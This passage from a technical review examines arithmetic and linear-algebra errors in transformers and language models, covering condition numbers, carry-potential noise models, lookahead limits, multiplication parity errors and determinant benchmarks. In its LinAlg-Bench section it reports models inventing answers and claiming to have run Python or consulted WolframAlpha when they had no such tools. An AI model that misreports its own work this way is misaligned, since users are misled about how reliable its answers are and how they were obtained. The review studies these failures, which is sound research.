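Charton's results also contain good evidence that κ affects a solver's error. Every solver did badly at inverting matrices whose eigenvalues follow the Marchenko–Pastur law, which describes the eigenvalues of XᵀX for a random matrix X. These matrices have a median κ of 190, and a quarter have κ above 885. Training on them made little difference, as the solver that did so passed on only 16% of them and the best of the other solvers passed on 17%.

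The solver trained on Marchenko–Pastur matrices had still learned to invert. It passed on 85% of absolute-semicircle matrices, which are much better conditioned, even though it had not trained on them. If only familiarity mattered, one would expect it to do worse on these than on the matrices it had trained on.

Nor are Marchenko–Pastur matrices difficult for every task. When Charton trained solvers to compute eigenvalues, the one trained on these matrices was right on 100% of them, and the Gaussian and Laplace solvers were right on 99% and 100%. Computing eigenvalues stays well-conditioned however large κ is. So on the same kind of matrix, transformers succeeded at the well-conditioned problem and failed at the ill-conditioned one. (The inversion scores may exaggerate the contrast, since three-digit rounding alone can make a nearly correct inverse fail at large κ.)

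The table shows the same thing among positive matrices. For each of the four solvers trained on plenty of them, the pass rate falls as the median κ rises from 9.5 to 14.3 to 190. The semicircle solver, trained on hardly any, does not follow this order, since it does better on absolute-Laplace matrices than on the better-conditioned absolute-semicircle ones.

κ therefore ranks problems by difficulty once they are of a kind the solver has learned to handle. It does not identify those kinds. An ill-conditioned training set doesn't necessarily widen the range either. Charton had expected solvers to generalise best if their training matrices covered a wide range of κ. But the uniform distribution, which has the lowest condition numbers of all seven, with a median of 6.3, produced a solver that generalised about as well as the Gaussian and Laplace ones.

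### Do the networks interpolate?

Researchers disagree about what these results show about how the networks work. According to *Understanding and Relaxing the Limitations of Transformers for Linear Algebra*, current transformers for linear algebra "operate as statistical interpolators" and do not discover algorithms that carry over to other distributions. They also do poorly on matrices of a different size from those in training. Charton argues that his results rule out mere interpolation between memorised examples.

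Charton's main evidence comes from larger matrices. Solvers trained on 8 × 8 matrices with Gaussian or Laplace eigenvalues computed the eigenvalues of absolute-semicircle matrices with 100% accuracy, although only 0.4% of their training matrices, or about 140,000 of 36 million, had all positive eigenvalues. That is far too few to put one near every new matrix, because a symmetric 8 × 8 matrix has 36 independent entries, so the solver cannot have copied the answer to a similar example.

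Solvers also sometimes learned a distribution better by training on a different one. On 8 × 8 semicircle matrices, the Gaussian solver reached 99% accuracy after 11.4 million examples, while the solver trained on semicircle matrices was at 0.5% after 36 million. If solvers only interpolated between training examples, the semicircle-trained solver should have done better.

These arguments are strong against memorisation but weaker against the broader claim. A network can fit a smooth function to millions of examples, and so answer correctly on matrices it has never seen, without having learned a procedure that works for all matrices. The failures at 1.3 times the training scale look like the result of such a fit. Charton and the critics partly mean different things by "interpolate".

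A network that fails on unfamiliar inputs may still have learned an algorithm. The iterative rule that Lutz and colleagues extracted can break down on matrices larger than those seen in training. Liu and colleagues' linear attention network learned to compute gradient steps almost to machine precision, but its iterations diverged on larger solutions. Both networks perform a recognisable numerical method within a limited range.

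The critics combine several proposed changes in a network called RangeFormer. It represents matrices through a learned projection, uses linear attention, applies its layers in a loop, and trains on a varied collection of structured matrices. They report much better accuracy on matrices from the Matrix Market, a public collection drawn from practical applications. These changes could widen the range in which κ is a useful guide, but testing that would require measuring the backward error on individual matrices and comparing inputs with the same κ.

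To predict whether an existing solver will fail on a matrix, one could first check whether the matrix resembles the training examples in the size of its entries, its overall scale and the signs of its eigenvalues. If it does, one would then apply a threshold on κ. The limits for the first check would come from the training records. For Charton's semicircle solver, this two-step test would reject nearly all the absolute-semicircle matrices that κ alone would accept.

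## Addition: errors near carry boundaries

The condition number of a sum is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers added, divided by the absolute value of the result. If all the numbers are positive, this equals 1, so adding them cannot magnify a relative error in any of them. A solver with a small backward error should therefore add them accurately, yet language models often get long sums wrong. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Qwen3-4B, a small open model. For 651,507,672,825 + 369,229,089,834 + 294,552,136,401, it answered 1,315,289,000,060. The correct sum is 1,315,288,899,060.

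This answer has a relative error of less than one part in ten million, which is very good by the standards of numerical analysis. But a sum normally counts as correct only if every digit is right, and four of these digits are wrong. The condition number doesn't capture this failure because it describes the size of the answer rather than its individual digits.

### The distance to the nearest jump

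The digits of a sum change in jumps. In 256 + 142 = 398, changing 142 to 143 leaves the sum's first digit at 3, but changing it to 144 makes that digit 4. The classical condition number of the digit is zero except at a jump, where it is infinite. It is therefore zero for both 256 + 142, which is 2 short of a jump, and 231 + 124 = 355, which is 45 short of one.

The distance to the jump is more informative. A matrix's condition number already measures a distance of this kind, because its reciprocal is the relative distance to the nearest singular matrix. *On condition numbers and the distance to the nearest ill-posed problem* (Demmel, 1987) shows that something similar holds for eigenvalues, eigenvectors, polynomial zeros and a problem in control theory. In each case, the distance to the nearest problem with an infinite condition number is proportional to the reciprocal of the condition number,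 or at least bounded by a multiple of it.

The reason is that these condition numbers grow very fast near such a problem. In the steepest direction, κ rises at a rate of at least mκ² for some constant m, so 1/κ falls at a rate of at least m. It therefore reaches zero within a distance of 1/(mκ), and at that point κ is infinite. But *Ill-conditionedness needs not be componentwise near to ill-posedness for least squares problems* (Rump, 1999) showed that the relation fails for least squares when the distance is measured entry by entry.

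We can use the relation to define a digit's condition number as 1/d, where d is the distance to the nearest jump. Demmel did not apply the idea to digits, and researchers who study addition in language models do not appear to have either. The definition is an analogy, and its usefulness depends on whether 1/d predicts errors.

### The carry as a noisy estimate

Wen and colleagues' explanation of carry errors, which they call the noisy quantization model, fits this definition well. It starts from the carry potential Φ, the value that the lower digits pass to a column before rounding. If r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on, then

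Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

The true carry is Φ rounded down to a whole number. Wen and colleagues suppose that the network has only an estimate of it, Φ + ε, where ε is random noise from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The network then rounds the estimate down. The digit comes out wrong if the noise has pushed the estimate across a whole number, which happens with probability

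P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ).

Here δ is the fractional part of Φ, and Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The first term covers lost carries and the second covers false ones.

Suppose, for example, that σ = 0.05. In 231 + 124, the tens digits sum to 5 and the units digits to 5, so the hundreds digit has Φ = 0.55. The noise would have to exceed 0.45, or nine standard deviations, to produce a false carry, so the digit is safe. In 256 + 142, the tens digits sum to 9 and the units digits to 8, which gives Φ = 0.98. Noise of only 0.02, or 0.4 standard deviations, is now enough to produce a false carry, so the hundreds digit should be wrong about Q(0.4) = 34% of the time.

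The condition number 1/d is about 2 for the first sum and 50 for the second. An error requires ε to be larger than d, so the product of ε and 1/d must be larger than 1. The error rule for linear systems also uses the product of a condition number and a backward error. Here the backward error is ε, which measures how far the network has in effect moved the problem. For example, a first digit of 4 is wrong for 256 + 142 but correct for the nearby sum 256 + 144.

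The formula needs one correction because it gives a 50% chance of losing a carry that does not exist when Φ is 0, as in 300 + 200. With two numbers, the carry is always 0 or 1, so the only real jump is at Φ = 1.

### Tests of the noise model

Wen and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. They stopped each answer at its first wrong digit, so every digit they analysed followed only correct digits. Errors were most common when Φ was near 1 or 2 and least common near halfway values such as 1.5. The best fit to the off-by-one errors had σ ≈ 0.05, and the fitted curve explained 80% of the variation in the error rate. The fits for two other models each explained about 70% of the variation, with σ ≈ 0.05 for Qwen3-8B on sums of 12-digit numbers and σ ≈ 0.07 for Gemma-3-4B on sums of ten-digit numbers.

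Most wrong digits were off by one, as the noise model predicts. At the fifth digit of the answer, 657 of the 705 errors were off by one. The first and last digits did not follow the curve, in the last digit's case because it never receives a carry.

The researchers also changed the network's internal state directly. They found the direction from states with a carry of 1 to states with a carry of 2, and measured how far they had to push the state along it before the output digit changed. For two digits with Φ = 1.62 and 2.36, the required push was about 0.5. For two wrong digits with Φ = 1.96 and 2.00, it was about 0.1 and 0.3. This is only four examples, but they suggest that something like Φ exists inside the network and affects its output.

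The fitted curve predicts where errors occur better than how many occur. For random digits, the formula gives an average error rate of about 0.8σ per digit, or 4% for σ = 0.05. At that rate, about two thirds of sums with ten digits that receive a carry should be correct. In a later experiment on the same kind of sum, Qwen3-4B got only 28% right. Some of the additional errors may have other causes, but since so many are off by one, a single normal distribution probably understates how often the carry goes wrong.

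σ also depends on how many numbers the network is adding. It rose to 0.12 for sums of four numbers and to 0.25 for sums of five. At σ = 0.25, errors can occur in any column, since even Φ = 1.5 has an error rate of about 5%. Forecasting errors from Φ therefore requires measuring σ separately for each kind of sum. More training may also reduce σ. Wen and colleagues examined small transformers that other researchers had trained only to add. A partly trained one made errors in the usual pattern, while in a fully trained one the internal states for different digits formed more clearly separated clusters.

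Φ depends only on the numbers to be added, so it can be used to forecast errors. But like κ for a matrix, it takes a lot of computation to find exactly, because this requires adding up the lower columns, which is most of the computation needed to find the answer.

### Using the carry potential to correct errors

Wen and colleagues also built a check that uses two probes, small networks trained to estimate the column's own digit sum and its carry potential Φ from Qwen3-4B's internal state. If no carry within a tolerance of the estimated Φ can produce the model's digit, the check replaces that digit with the one the two estimates imply.

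| Tolerance on Φ | Wrong digits corrected | Right digits left alone | Digits right afterwards | Whole sums right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | – | – | 86.3% | 28.1% |
| 0 | 44.4% | 94.1% | 87.3% | 23.2% |
| 0.1 | 30.5% | 98.1% | 89.6% | 32.4% |

With no tolerance, the check corrects about six digits in every hundred but changes about five correct digits to wrong ones, and fewer whole sums are correct than before. With a tolerance of 0.1, the check leaves borderline cases unchanged. It then corrects about four digits in every hundred and makes fewer than two wrong.

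The improvement is modest because the estimate of Φ is inaccurate. When the researchers supplied the true carry and kept the estimated column sum, 96.0% of digits were right. When they supplied the true column sum and kept the estimated carry, only 90.5% were right. A check most needs to catch borderline errors, but a small mistake in the estimate of Φ also does the most harm in those cases. On Qwen3-8B, the check raised the share of correct sums only from 56.3% to 57.1%. A simpler method, which replaced each digit with a probe's prediction of the correct digit, reached 64.4%.

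### Close carries in long sums

Much larger models make the same kind of error. In *AI-rithmetic*, a Google study, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked several commercial models to add two random numbers and write just the answer. Each model got 100 problems at each length from 1 to 100 digits. As the numbers grew longer, accuracy fell well below 100% for every model except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. That version also failed sometimes, because it either didn't run code or miscopied the result.

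Two types of error accounted for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's wrong answers, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. One is misalignment, where the model adds the numbers as if one had been shifted sideways. The other is a mistake at a close carry, a column whose digits, plus any carry into it, sum to 9 or 10. If the sum is 9 and the model carries anyway, the next digit to the left is too large by one, as when an answer to 10 + 19 begins with a 3. If the sum is 10 and the model fails to carry, that digit is too small by one. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were at close carries, and most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were misalignments.

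A column's sum, including the carry into it, is 10Φ rounded down, where Φ is the carry potential of the column to its left. A close carry, meaning a sum of 9 or 10, therefore occurs exactly when Φ lies between 0.9 and 1.1. With σ = 0.05, about 98% of the errors in the noise model fall within this range. The Google study and Wen and colleagues thus largely agree on which columns are prone to errors, although one tested large commercial models on two numbers and the other tested small open models on three.

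They differ on how the danger varies. Bie and colleagues assume that a model fails at every close carry with the same probability p, independently of the others. A sum with n close carries then comes out right with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

About 20% of columns in a random sum are close carries, so a sum of two 75-digit numbers has around 15. If p were 1%, the model would get 86% of such sums right, and if p were 5%, only 46%. To test the assumption, the researchers took sums with exactly 15 close carries, set p to match the model's overall error rate on them, and counted how many close carries the model got right before its first error. The counts mostly matched the prediction, especially for Gemma 3 27B, but several models were less likely than predicted to fail at the last close carry.

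In the noise model, by contrast, the error rate at a close carry depends on how far Φ is from the jump. With σ = 0.05, the error rate is 34% at Φ = 0.98 but 4% at Φ = 0.91. It averages about 20% over the range from 0.9 to 1.1.

The test with 15 close carries cannot distinguish these two accounts. If each close carry has its own risk, and the risks vary roughly independently from column to column, the average success rate is still about (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is now the average risk. The number of close carries passed before the first error also follows nearly the same pattern. Distinguishing the accounts would require sorting the close carries by Φ and comparing their error rates, which Bie and colleagues do not report.

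The difference would matter most for accurate models. For small σ, the average risk at a close carry is about 4σ, so p = 1% corresponds to σ = 0.0025. At that σ, a carry potential of 0.98 is eight standard deviations from the jump, so an error there is extremely unlikely. Nearly all the model's errors would come from the few close carries within about 0.005 of the jump, whereas under the constant-p account they would be spread evenly over all close carries.

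In random sums, the number of close carries grows with length, so length alone predicts much of the difficulty. Counting close carries improves the forecast when the count is unusual for the length. With p = 5%, a 75-digit sum with 11 close carries would be correct 57% of the time, and one with 19 would be correct 38% of the time.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones probably make fewer mistakes. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 multiplications right, with numbers of up to nine digits, in *LLM Mental Math*, an informal test updated in June 2026. No one appears to have repeated the 100-digit addition test on the newer models.

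### Noise or a short lookahead?

Language models normally write a sum from left to right, so they must choose the first digit before working out the carries that affect it. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) proposes that the models look only one column ahead. When two numbers are added, a next column whose digits sum to 8 or less never produces a carry, and one whose digits sum to 10 or more always does. If the digits sum to 9, the carry depends on columns further to the right, so the proposed rule picks 0 or 1 at random and is wrong half the time.

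Baeumel and colleagues calculate that this rule gets the first digit right 97.4% of the time, close to what they measured for Gemma-7B (97.1% and 98.0% with two kinds of prompt) and Mistral-7B (94.6% and 97.5%). The calculation treats all 19 possible column sums as equally likely. But 10 of the 100 pairs of digits add up to 9, so the rule should be right only about 95% of the time, and three of the four measurements are clearly higher.

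Their more direct test used five sets of 100 three-digit sums, with a different carry pattern in each set. The two sums worked out above come from their examples. The table compares the error rates on the hundreds digit with the rates expected from the lookahead rule and the noise model. The noise column assumes σ = 0.05 and digits that are random apart from the stated pattern.

| Pattern | Example | Φ in the example | Lookahead rule | Noise model | Mistral | Gemma |
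|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 | 0.55 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Carry from units only | 236 + 125 | 0.61 | 0% | 2% | 0% | 1% |
| Carry from tens | 252 + 163 | 1.15 | 0% | 3% | 0% | 1% |
| Tens sum to 9, no carry | 256 + 142 | 0.98 | 50% | 24% | 29% | 14% |
| Tens sum to 9, carry from units | 246 + 155 | 1.01 | 50% | 32% | 23% | 19% |

Both accounts correctly predict which two sets are difficult. The noise model predicts the error rates on those sets more accurately, even though its σ comes from a different network. The lookahead rule does slightly better on the second and third sets, where the noise model predicts about five errors in 200 sums, but Mistral made none and Gemma made two. These counts are too small to show which account is better.

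The third network, Llama-3-8B, made almost no errors on any of the five sets. It writes three digits as a single token, so it produces the whole answer at once. On six-digit sums, where the answer takes two tokens, its accuracy fell sharply when a carry had to pass through the column just beyond the first token. Larger tokens seem to move the problem to the boundary between tokens.

A short lookahead could produce Wen and colleagues' error curve without random noise. Suppose a network reads the next column exactly and replaces everything beyond it with an average value. When k numbers are added, the ignored columns contribute one tenth of a quantity that behaves like the sum of k random numbers between 0 and 1, so the estimate of Φ has an error with standard deviation √(k/12)/10. For three numbers that is 0.05, the same as the σ fitted to Qwen3-4B. Such a network would fail about half the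 time when Φ is very close to 1, and never when Φ is more than 0.1 away from 1.

The match may be a coincidence. For four and five numbers, the same calculation gives 0.058 and 0.065, far below the fitted values of 0.12 and 0.25, so a one-column lookahead cannot be the whole explanation. Still, the match means that the shape of the error curve alone is weak evidence for random noise.

Comparing sums with the same Φ would distinguish between the explanations. In both 250 + 150 and 245 + 155, the hundreds digit has Φ = 1.00 and the answer is 400, so the noise model predicts the same error rate for both. With a one-column lookahead, the first sum is easy because its tens digits add up to 10, but the second is a 50/50 guess because its tens digits add up to 9. Testing many such pairs would take only a few hundred short prompts.

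### Writing the digits from right to left

Neither explanation has to apply to a solver that starts from the right. In *The Confidence Shortcut*, Kim and No (2026) studied masked diffusion models, which can fill in the digits of an answer in any order and normally start with the ones they are most confident about. They trained small models to add 32-digit numbers and tested them on sums with long runs of columns whose digits add up to 9. A carry passes through such a run unchanged, so the digit at the run's left end depends on a column far to the right. After 28 such columns, Φ is within 10⁻²⁸ of 1. A network that estimated Φ with any realistic amount of noise would be wrong about half the time.

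| Training method | Ordinary sums | Runs of 28 or more, most confident first | Runs of 28 or more, right to left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100% | 99.2% | 100% |
| PUMA | 99.9% | 90.8% | 100% |
| PAPL | 99.9% | 2.6% | 3.0% |

PUMA and PAPL are training methods that emphasise the predictions a model finds easy. The PUMA network solved all of the longest cases when it worked from right to left, but failed on 9% of them in its usual order. Working from the right, the network can tell from each finished digit whether that column produced a carry, so the next digit depends only on its immediate neighbour. The distance from Φ to the jump therefore no longer matters. For a digit, 1/d measures how hard the carry is to estimate in a single step. A solver that works out the carry column by column avoids this difficulty.

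The errors also followed a pattern. The PUMA network sometimes filled in the digit at the left end of a run before any digit in the run. It did this 751 times, each time behaving as if the carry into that column were the same as the carry out of it. The digit was right 441 times and wrong 310 times. LLaDA-8B, a large diffusion language model, made similar errors. On 200 sums with a run of 28, it failed on 8.5% when it filled in the digits in its usual order and on none when it filled them in from right to left.

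Ordinary language models can get some of the same benefit by writing out the addition step by step. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), accuracy on written-out sums generally fell as the numbers got longer, but not steadily as the carry chains did. Some problems built to have long chains were easier than more varied problems with shorter chains. Multiplication does not fit the pattern well either. *Close enough?* (2026) found that small Qwen3.5 models often got the tens digit of a product wrong by an even number instead of by one.

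### Misaligned numbers

The distance to a carry does not affect misalignment, the other main type of error in the Google study. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits matched the sum with one number shifted by up to ten places. A random answer would match about 0.002% of the time. Shifting one number by a single place can change the answer by a factor of several, and when κ = 1, a solver with a small backward error should not make errors that large. Here the backward error is large, because the model has in effect added a different pair of numbers.

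The size of the shift depended on how the model divides numbers into tokens. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o use three-digit tokens and most often shifted numbers by three places, while the Gemini and Gemma models use single-digit tokens and usually shifted them by one. GPT-5 also groups digits in threes from the left, so a number whose length is not a multiple of three ends in a shorter token. GPT-5 was noticeably more accurate when the length was a multiple of three, especially for long numbers.

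A forecast of misalignment would therefore use the length of the numbers and the model's tokenizer. But mixed token sizes are not the only cause, since the models with single-digit tokens tended to make more misalignment errors overall.

Layout can also cause failures on very easy sums. Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, trained a tiny language model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. The model got 92% of them right in the training format, such as 49+07, but only 0.08% when the same sums had an extra zero before each number, as in 049+007. The added zeros do not change the carry potential at any of the original columns. As with matrices, an input's distance from a jump is informative only once the input is known to resemble the training examples.

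### Subtracting nearly equal numbers

Subtraction is a better test of the classical condition number, because there it can be large. For positive a and b, the condition number of a − b is

(a + b) / |a − b|,

which grows without limit as the two numbers approach each other. *OFP-Repair* (2025) gives the example of 3.14159265358973 − 3.14159265358972. The answer should be 10⁻¹⁴, but ordinary double precision gives about 1.021 × 10⁻¹⁴, an error of 2%. The condition number is about 6 × 10¹⁴, and multiplying it by the unit roundoff gives a limit of about 7%. The subtraction itself introduces no error here. It exposes the tiny errors made in storing the two numbers.

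For the subtraction a − b, the classical condition number κ also measures the distance to a jump. The smallest relative change to both numbers that makes them equal is |a − b| / (a + b), or 1/κ, and a larger change in the same directions flips the sign of the answer. For 731 − 729, κ is 730, so changing each number by about 0.14% makes them equal. A language model that represented both numbers internally with errors of up to 0.1% could easily give 1 or 3 instead of 2.

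No one appears to have tested whether language models fail more often on such pairs. The closest study, *Can LLMs subtract numbers?* (Jobanputra, Walter and colleagues, 2025), compared addition and subtraction in eight language models. Qwen3-8B was right on almost 100% of additions but only about 57% of subtractions. The failures were mostly on problems with negative answers, where the models often gave the right number without its minus sign. Several models were nearly perfect on a − b when a was larger than b, but right less than 5% of the time when a was smaller.

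Conditioning cannot explain the missing sign, because it was missing whether the two numbers were close together or far apart. Training the models to follow instructions largely fixed the problem, raising accuracy on negative answers to between 88% and 100%. The models may still make errors on nearly equal numbers despite their nearly perfect scores on positive answers. Two random numbers below 1,000 differ by 10 or less only about 2% of the time, so such errors would barely lower the average.

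Results for addition may not apply to subtraction. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) compared the 100 neurons per layer that mattered most for each operation and found an average overlap of 9% to 20%, depending on the digit. There is also some evidence that language models have difficulty recognising cancellation (the loss of accuracy from subtracting nearly equal numbers) in code, although this is a different skill from subtracting accurately. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Floating-Point Error Classification* (2026), they scored an average of 0.62 out of 1 at detecting cancellation, compared with 0.83 for division by zero.

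A direct test would have to separate the effect of the condition number from that of borrowing, the counterpart of carrying. Neither 738 − 731 nor 738 − 211 needs a borrow, but κ is 210 for the first and about 1.8 for the second. If models do worse on pairs like the first, the classical condition number is relevant to their errors. Comparing 738 − 731 with 731 − 724 would measure the effect of borrowing, since both differences are 7 and κ is almost the same, but only the second needs a borrow.

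## Multiplication and long calculations: errors from length and layout

The condition number κ of a product is 2 for any two factors, because raising both by 1% raises the product by about 2%. κ therefore gives the same prediction for every multiplication. For addition, the carry potential Φ predicted errors better than κ did. Long multiplication ends with adding partial products, so Φ might also predict errors there.

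### Products in small language models

In *Close enough?* (October 2026), William Bolton, Bezawit Tilaye and Huw Day tested five small open models on 16,991 multiplications. The set contained every pair of factors with one or two digits and random samples of longer pairs, up to three digits by four. The models had to answer immediately, without tools or written working.

Φ was calculated for each column as for addition, using the column sums of the partial products. In 99 × 99, the units column sums to 81 and the tens column to 162, so the hundreds digit has Φ = 16.2 + 0.81 = 17.01. By comparison, Φ never exceeds 3 when adding three numbers.

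When Qwen3.5-2B multiplied two-digit numbers, its errors did not cluster around whole values of Φ. The best fit of Wen and colleagues' noise model (σ = 0.13) predicted the error rates worse than a constant equal to their average (R² = −1.74). Bolton and colleagues suggest that errors from several partial products overlap and blur the pattern. Products without carries, such as 40 × 22, were still easier than products with many.

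Blurring can't be the whole explanation, because the wrong digits usually had the same parity as the correct ones (both even or both odd). Of the 3,542 tens digits that Qwen3.5-2B got wrong, 92.7% had the correct parity, whereas random guessing would give 44.4%. Noise in a column total can't produce this pattern if small errors are more likely than large ones. Being off by one would then be at least as common as being off by two, and off by three at least as common as off by four, so at most half of the errors could preserve parity.

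| Model | Products right | Wrong tens digits with the correct parity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 60.8% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 56.4% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 50.4% | 67.9% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 28.8% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.0% | 45.2% |

Only the Qwen models show the effect. Gemma and Llama may have been too inaccurate for any pattern to appear, but accuracy doesn't explain the differences among the Qwen models, since the most accurate of them shows a much weaker effect than Qwen3.5-2B.

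In the highest columns, by contrast, most of Qwen3.5-2B's wrong digits were off by one (64% in the ten-thousands column and 85% in the hundred-thousands column), although few of the products reach those columns. Its wrong answers had an average relative error of 1.1%, so at least 78% of them must have been within 5% of the right answer and would have passed with the 5% tolerance that Charton used for matrices.

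The network may estimate the size of a product and its last digits separately, and training experiments give this some support. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to multiply numbers of up to 40 digits by a single digit. The networks learned the digits from highest to lowest, except for the units digit, which they learned early and in parallel. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, also found that a one-layer transformer learned the first and last digits of such products fastest. The units digit needs no carry, and when the product has more digits than the multi-digit factor, its first digit is only a carry.

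An error in the first digit might still be predictable from how close the product is to a value where that digit changes. For example, an overestimate of 1% changes the first digit of 1,990 but not of 1,500. The published fit covers only products of two-digit numbers, so it does not test this for the higher columns.

### Determinants and eigenvalues without tools

A determinant combines many multiplications into one number, which is zero exactly when the matrix is singular. In *LinAlg-Bench*, Agarwal, Rajbhar and Tariq (2026) gave ten language models 660 problems on 3 × 3, 4 × 4 and 5 × 5 matrices. The problems covered nine tasks, with 50 determinants and 30 sets of eigenvalues at each size. The models could write out their working but could not run code or use other tools.

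Transposing a matrix or adding up its diagonal stayed easy for the models at every size, but computing determinants became harder as the matrices grew. The ten models together got 98.6% of determinants right for 3 × 3 matrices, 79.8% for 4 × 4 and 47.0% for 5 × 5. OpenAI's o1 and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 50 of the 5 × 5 determinants, while GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B solved none. The tests ran from December 2025 to May 2026.

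κ should not affect these scores. To first order, a small relative change to an n × n matrix changes its determinant by at most nκ times as much, so ill-conditioning can magnify an error here as well. But the entries are integers and only the exact answer counts. The tolerance τ is therefore zero, and any answer with a backward error above zero fails, whether κ is 2 or 2 million. A slip in the third line of working is equally fatal on both matrices.

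Agarwal and colleagues attribute the failures to the length of the calculation. Most of the weaker models used cofactor expansion, which reduces a 5 × 5 determinant to five 4 × 4 determinants with alternating signs, then reduces each of those in the same way. This takes 40 multiplications for a 4 × 4 matrix and 205 for a 5 × 5 one. If every multiplication had the same independent chance of being wrong, a model's accuracy at 5 × 5 would be its accuracy at 4 × 4 raised to the power 205/40. The table applies this rule to four models that mainly used cofactor expansion.

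| Model | 4 × 4, observed | 5 × 5, predicted | 5 × 5, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 94% | 73% | 74% |
| Mistral Large | 94% | 73% | 36% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86% | 46% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78% | 28% | 12% |

The predictions are rough, since each observed figure comes from only 50 matrices. DeepSeek's result is consistent with slips that occur independently. Llama's result is far lower than independent slips would predict, so something besides the number of chances to slip seems to get worse as the calculation grows.

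The number of operations does not seem to be the main problem either. Agarwal and colleagues told five of the models that had used cofactor expansion to use Gaussian elimination instead, which needs far fewer operations, but accuracy hardly improved. Mistral Large solved 26.9% of the determinants it had previously failed, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved one of 19. Errors usually began between the second and fourth steps, when the first fractions appeared. Each later row depends on those fractions, so one wrong numerator makes the later rows wrong too. Cofactor expansion involves more arithmetic, but its products are whole numbers and mostly do not depend on one another.

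Agarwal and colleagues also traced each of the 1,156 wrong answers to its first error, using an automated pipeline that agreed with human labels 92.6% of the time. Sign errors fell from 33.0% of failures at 3 × 3 to 17.2% at 5 × 5. Cases where a model stopped calculating and made up an answer rose from 17.0% to 47.1%. Some responses described running Python or consulting WolframAlpha, which the models could not do.

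Agarwal and colleagues interpret the shift as a working-memory limit that models reach at around 4 × 4, but much of it comes from a single task, finding eigenvalues. At 5 × 5, at least 205 of the roughly 312 made-up answers were for eigenvalue problems, which require finding the roots of a fifth-degree polynomial. The models got only 4 of 300 such problems right. On all other 5 × 5 tasks, at most 107 of 366 failures were made-up answers. Most wrong determinants therefore probably came from errors in calculations the models attempted.

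Some of the made-up eigenvalues would pass a weak check. Agarwal and colleagues examined 20 unsupported guesses, and in 45% of them the eigenvalues summed to the trace (the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries), as the true eigenvalues must.

Neither the paper nor the *LinAlg-Bench* dataset card reports κ for the matrices. Someone could add it, since the problems, the models' answers and the error labels are all public. Only six of the ten models would be informative for 5 × 5 determinants, because each of the other four got either all 50 right or all 50 wrong. Splitting the matrices into better-conditioned and worse-conditioned halves would leave 25 in each group, enough to detect a large effect but not a small one.

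If κ separated successes from failures at a fixed matrix size, that would suggest the models were estimating instead of calculating. A fairer test would also include the sizes of the numbers that arise during elimination, because long fractions are harder to copy and multiply correctly, and even a well-conditioned matrix can produce them.

### A model of accuracy by length

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that small errors accumulate and make the output wrong only when their total crosses a threshold. Independent slips would instead make accuracy decline steadily with length. They attribute the small errors to attention, the part of a transformer that determines which earlier tokens it uses. Each step of an addition depends only on two digits and a carry. If the network also gives slight weight to all the other digits, the resulting error grows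 with their number.

Let c be the length of the problem, such as the number of digits. Raju and Netrapalli suppose that the largest error during a calculation has q independent components, each following a normal distribution with a standard deviation proportional to c. The answer is right if the combined size of the components stays below the threshold. This gives an accuracy of

a(c) = P(χ²_q < q / (rc²)),

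where χ²_q is the sum of the squares of q independent standard normal variables, and r measures the noise relative to the threshold. (Raju and Netrapalli write the same quantity using incomplete gamma functions.) Both r and q have to be fitted to each model and task. When c reaches 1/√r, the average squared error equals the squared threshold, and for q of at least 1 the accuracy is then between 50% and 68%.

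For example, one experiment had Gemini 2.5 Pro multiply 7,869 by numbers of increasing length. Fitting the formula to the results gave r = 0.0079 and q = 4.8, so the critical length is about 11 digits. The table compares the fitted formula with a model of independent errors that gives the same accuracy at ten digits.

| Length of the second factor | Accumulating errors | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
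| 5 digits | over 99.9% | 85% |
| 10 digits | 72% | 72% |
| 20 digits | 10% | 52% |

Accuracy stays almost perfect up to a certain length and then drops quickly. Other researchers had described such drops as a collapse of reasoning. Raju and Netrapalli found the same pattern when the prompt contained the full algorithm, which makes it less likely that the models had failed to find a method.

They tested the formula on eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, using about 200,000 prompts. It fitted well in almost every case. The clear exception was ordinary addition with Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose accuracy varied erratically with length. When the prompt imposed a fixed procedure, the formula fitted that model too. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that without one, the model used different methods at different lengths, in which case no single pair of parameters could describe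 its accuracy.

The good fit is weaker evidence for the mechanism than for the shape of the curve. If the errors at different tokens were uncorrelated, the standard deviation would grow with √c instead of c. That version fitted equally well on average. Raju and Netrapalli prefer the version with c because it gives smaller values of q, which they interpret as the number of plausible wrong tokens. But the fitted values range from 0.24 to 13.9, and a quarter of a wrong token is hard to interpret. (The 0.24 comes from the case where the formula failed.)

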